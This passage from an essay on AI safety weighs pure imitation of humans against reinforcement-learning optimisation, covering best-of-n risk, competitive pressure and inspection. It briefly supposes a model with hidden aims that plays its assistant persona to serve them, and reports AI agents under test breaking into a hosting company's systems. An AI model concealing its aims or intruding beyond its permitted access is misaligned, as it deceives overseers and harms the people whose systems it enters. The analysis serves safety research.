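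All this falls well short of the fidelity that the case for imitation needs. The Assistant isn't a copy of anybody, so we can't use how rarely a demonstrator does something to limit how often the Assistant might do it. The evidence is also more about character than reasoning. A model could keep a friendly, recognisably human manner while reinforcement learning gave it ways of solving problems that no person uses, much as the silent teacher came from a model that had learned to write like people.

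Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account in *The persona selection model* is. At one extreme, the model could have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to serve them. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character without wanting anything. Whether models will stay this way as reinforcement learning grows is one of their open questions. A reader commenting on the paper called that question especially important and cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning starts to have a significant effect as it overtakes text prediction in computing power used.

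Dangerous behaviour doesn't show whether an optimised imitator still acts within the range of human behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People break into computers too, so the incident alone doesn't show that the agents had gone outside that range.

### The price of stopping at imitation

A laboratory could decide that adding optimisation is not worth the risk and run its imitators without any score. Carey's theorems support that choice when the score might miss large benefits as well as large harms, because exact imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee. Most open-ended research meets that condition. The imitators would still do a lot of work because they run fast, though none would be more brilliant than the scientists they imitate.

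The laboratory could also make limited exceptions. Picking the best of 100 drafts adds little danger where a computer can check the answer and a mistake does no lasting damage, such as when finding a shorter proof. Best-of-*n* is also easy to undo, because the imitator hasn't changed and the laboratory can go back to using a single draft. Cohen and colleagues describe their own repaired method as a middle course that could give "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe but could not reach the very best results.

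The objection to limiting optimisation is that competitors won't do the same. A company that sells imitators has to compete with companies whose models have also learned from scores, and customers will mostly notice which product works better. This pressure can also make a cautious developer less cautious over time. Going from the best of 10 drafts to the best of 20 only doubles the limit on risk. Each such doubling looks acceptable when somebody proposes it, but ten of them raise the limit about a thousandfold.

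This objection is strong if the purpose of imitation is business, but weaker if it is safety research, where the laboratory only has to get the results in time. Suppose the research needs 50 years of thinking at human speed. Imitators running 50 times faster would finish in one year, and an optimised system twice as fast as the imitators would finish in six months. If a competitor will build a dangerous AI in nine months, only the optimised system is fast enough. If the competitor will take two years, the imitators are also fast enough, and the laboratory does not need to take the extra risk of optimisation.

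The extra checking that an optimised system needs could also cancel out part of its lead. Reviewers of a faithful imitator's work look for the mistakes that scientists make, while reviewers of an optimised system's work must also look for results that earned a high score in some way they didn't foresee. If this doubles the review time and review is the bottleneck, a system that works twice as fast delivers no more approved research.

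A laboratory acting alone can stick to pure imitation only while it has a lead of this kind. Without one, it would need an agreement or a law that held other developers to similar limits, and inspectors would have to be able to tell an imitator from an optimised model. Inspectors would find it easier to check whether a developer had run reinforcement learning at all than to judge whether its penalty was strict enough, which is one practical argument for allowing only imitation.
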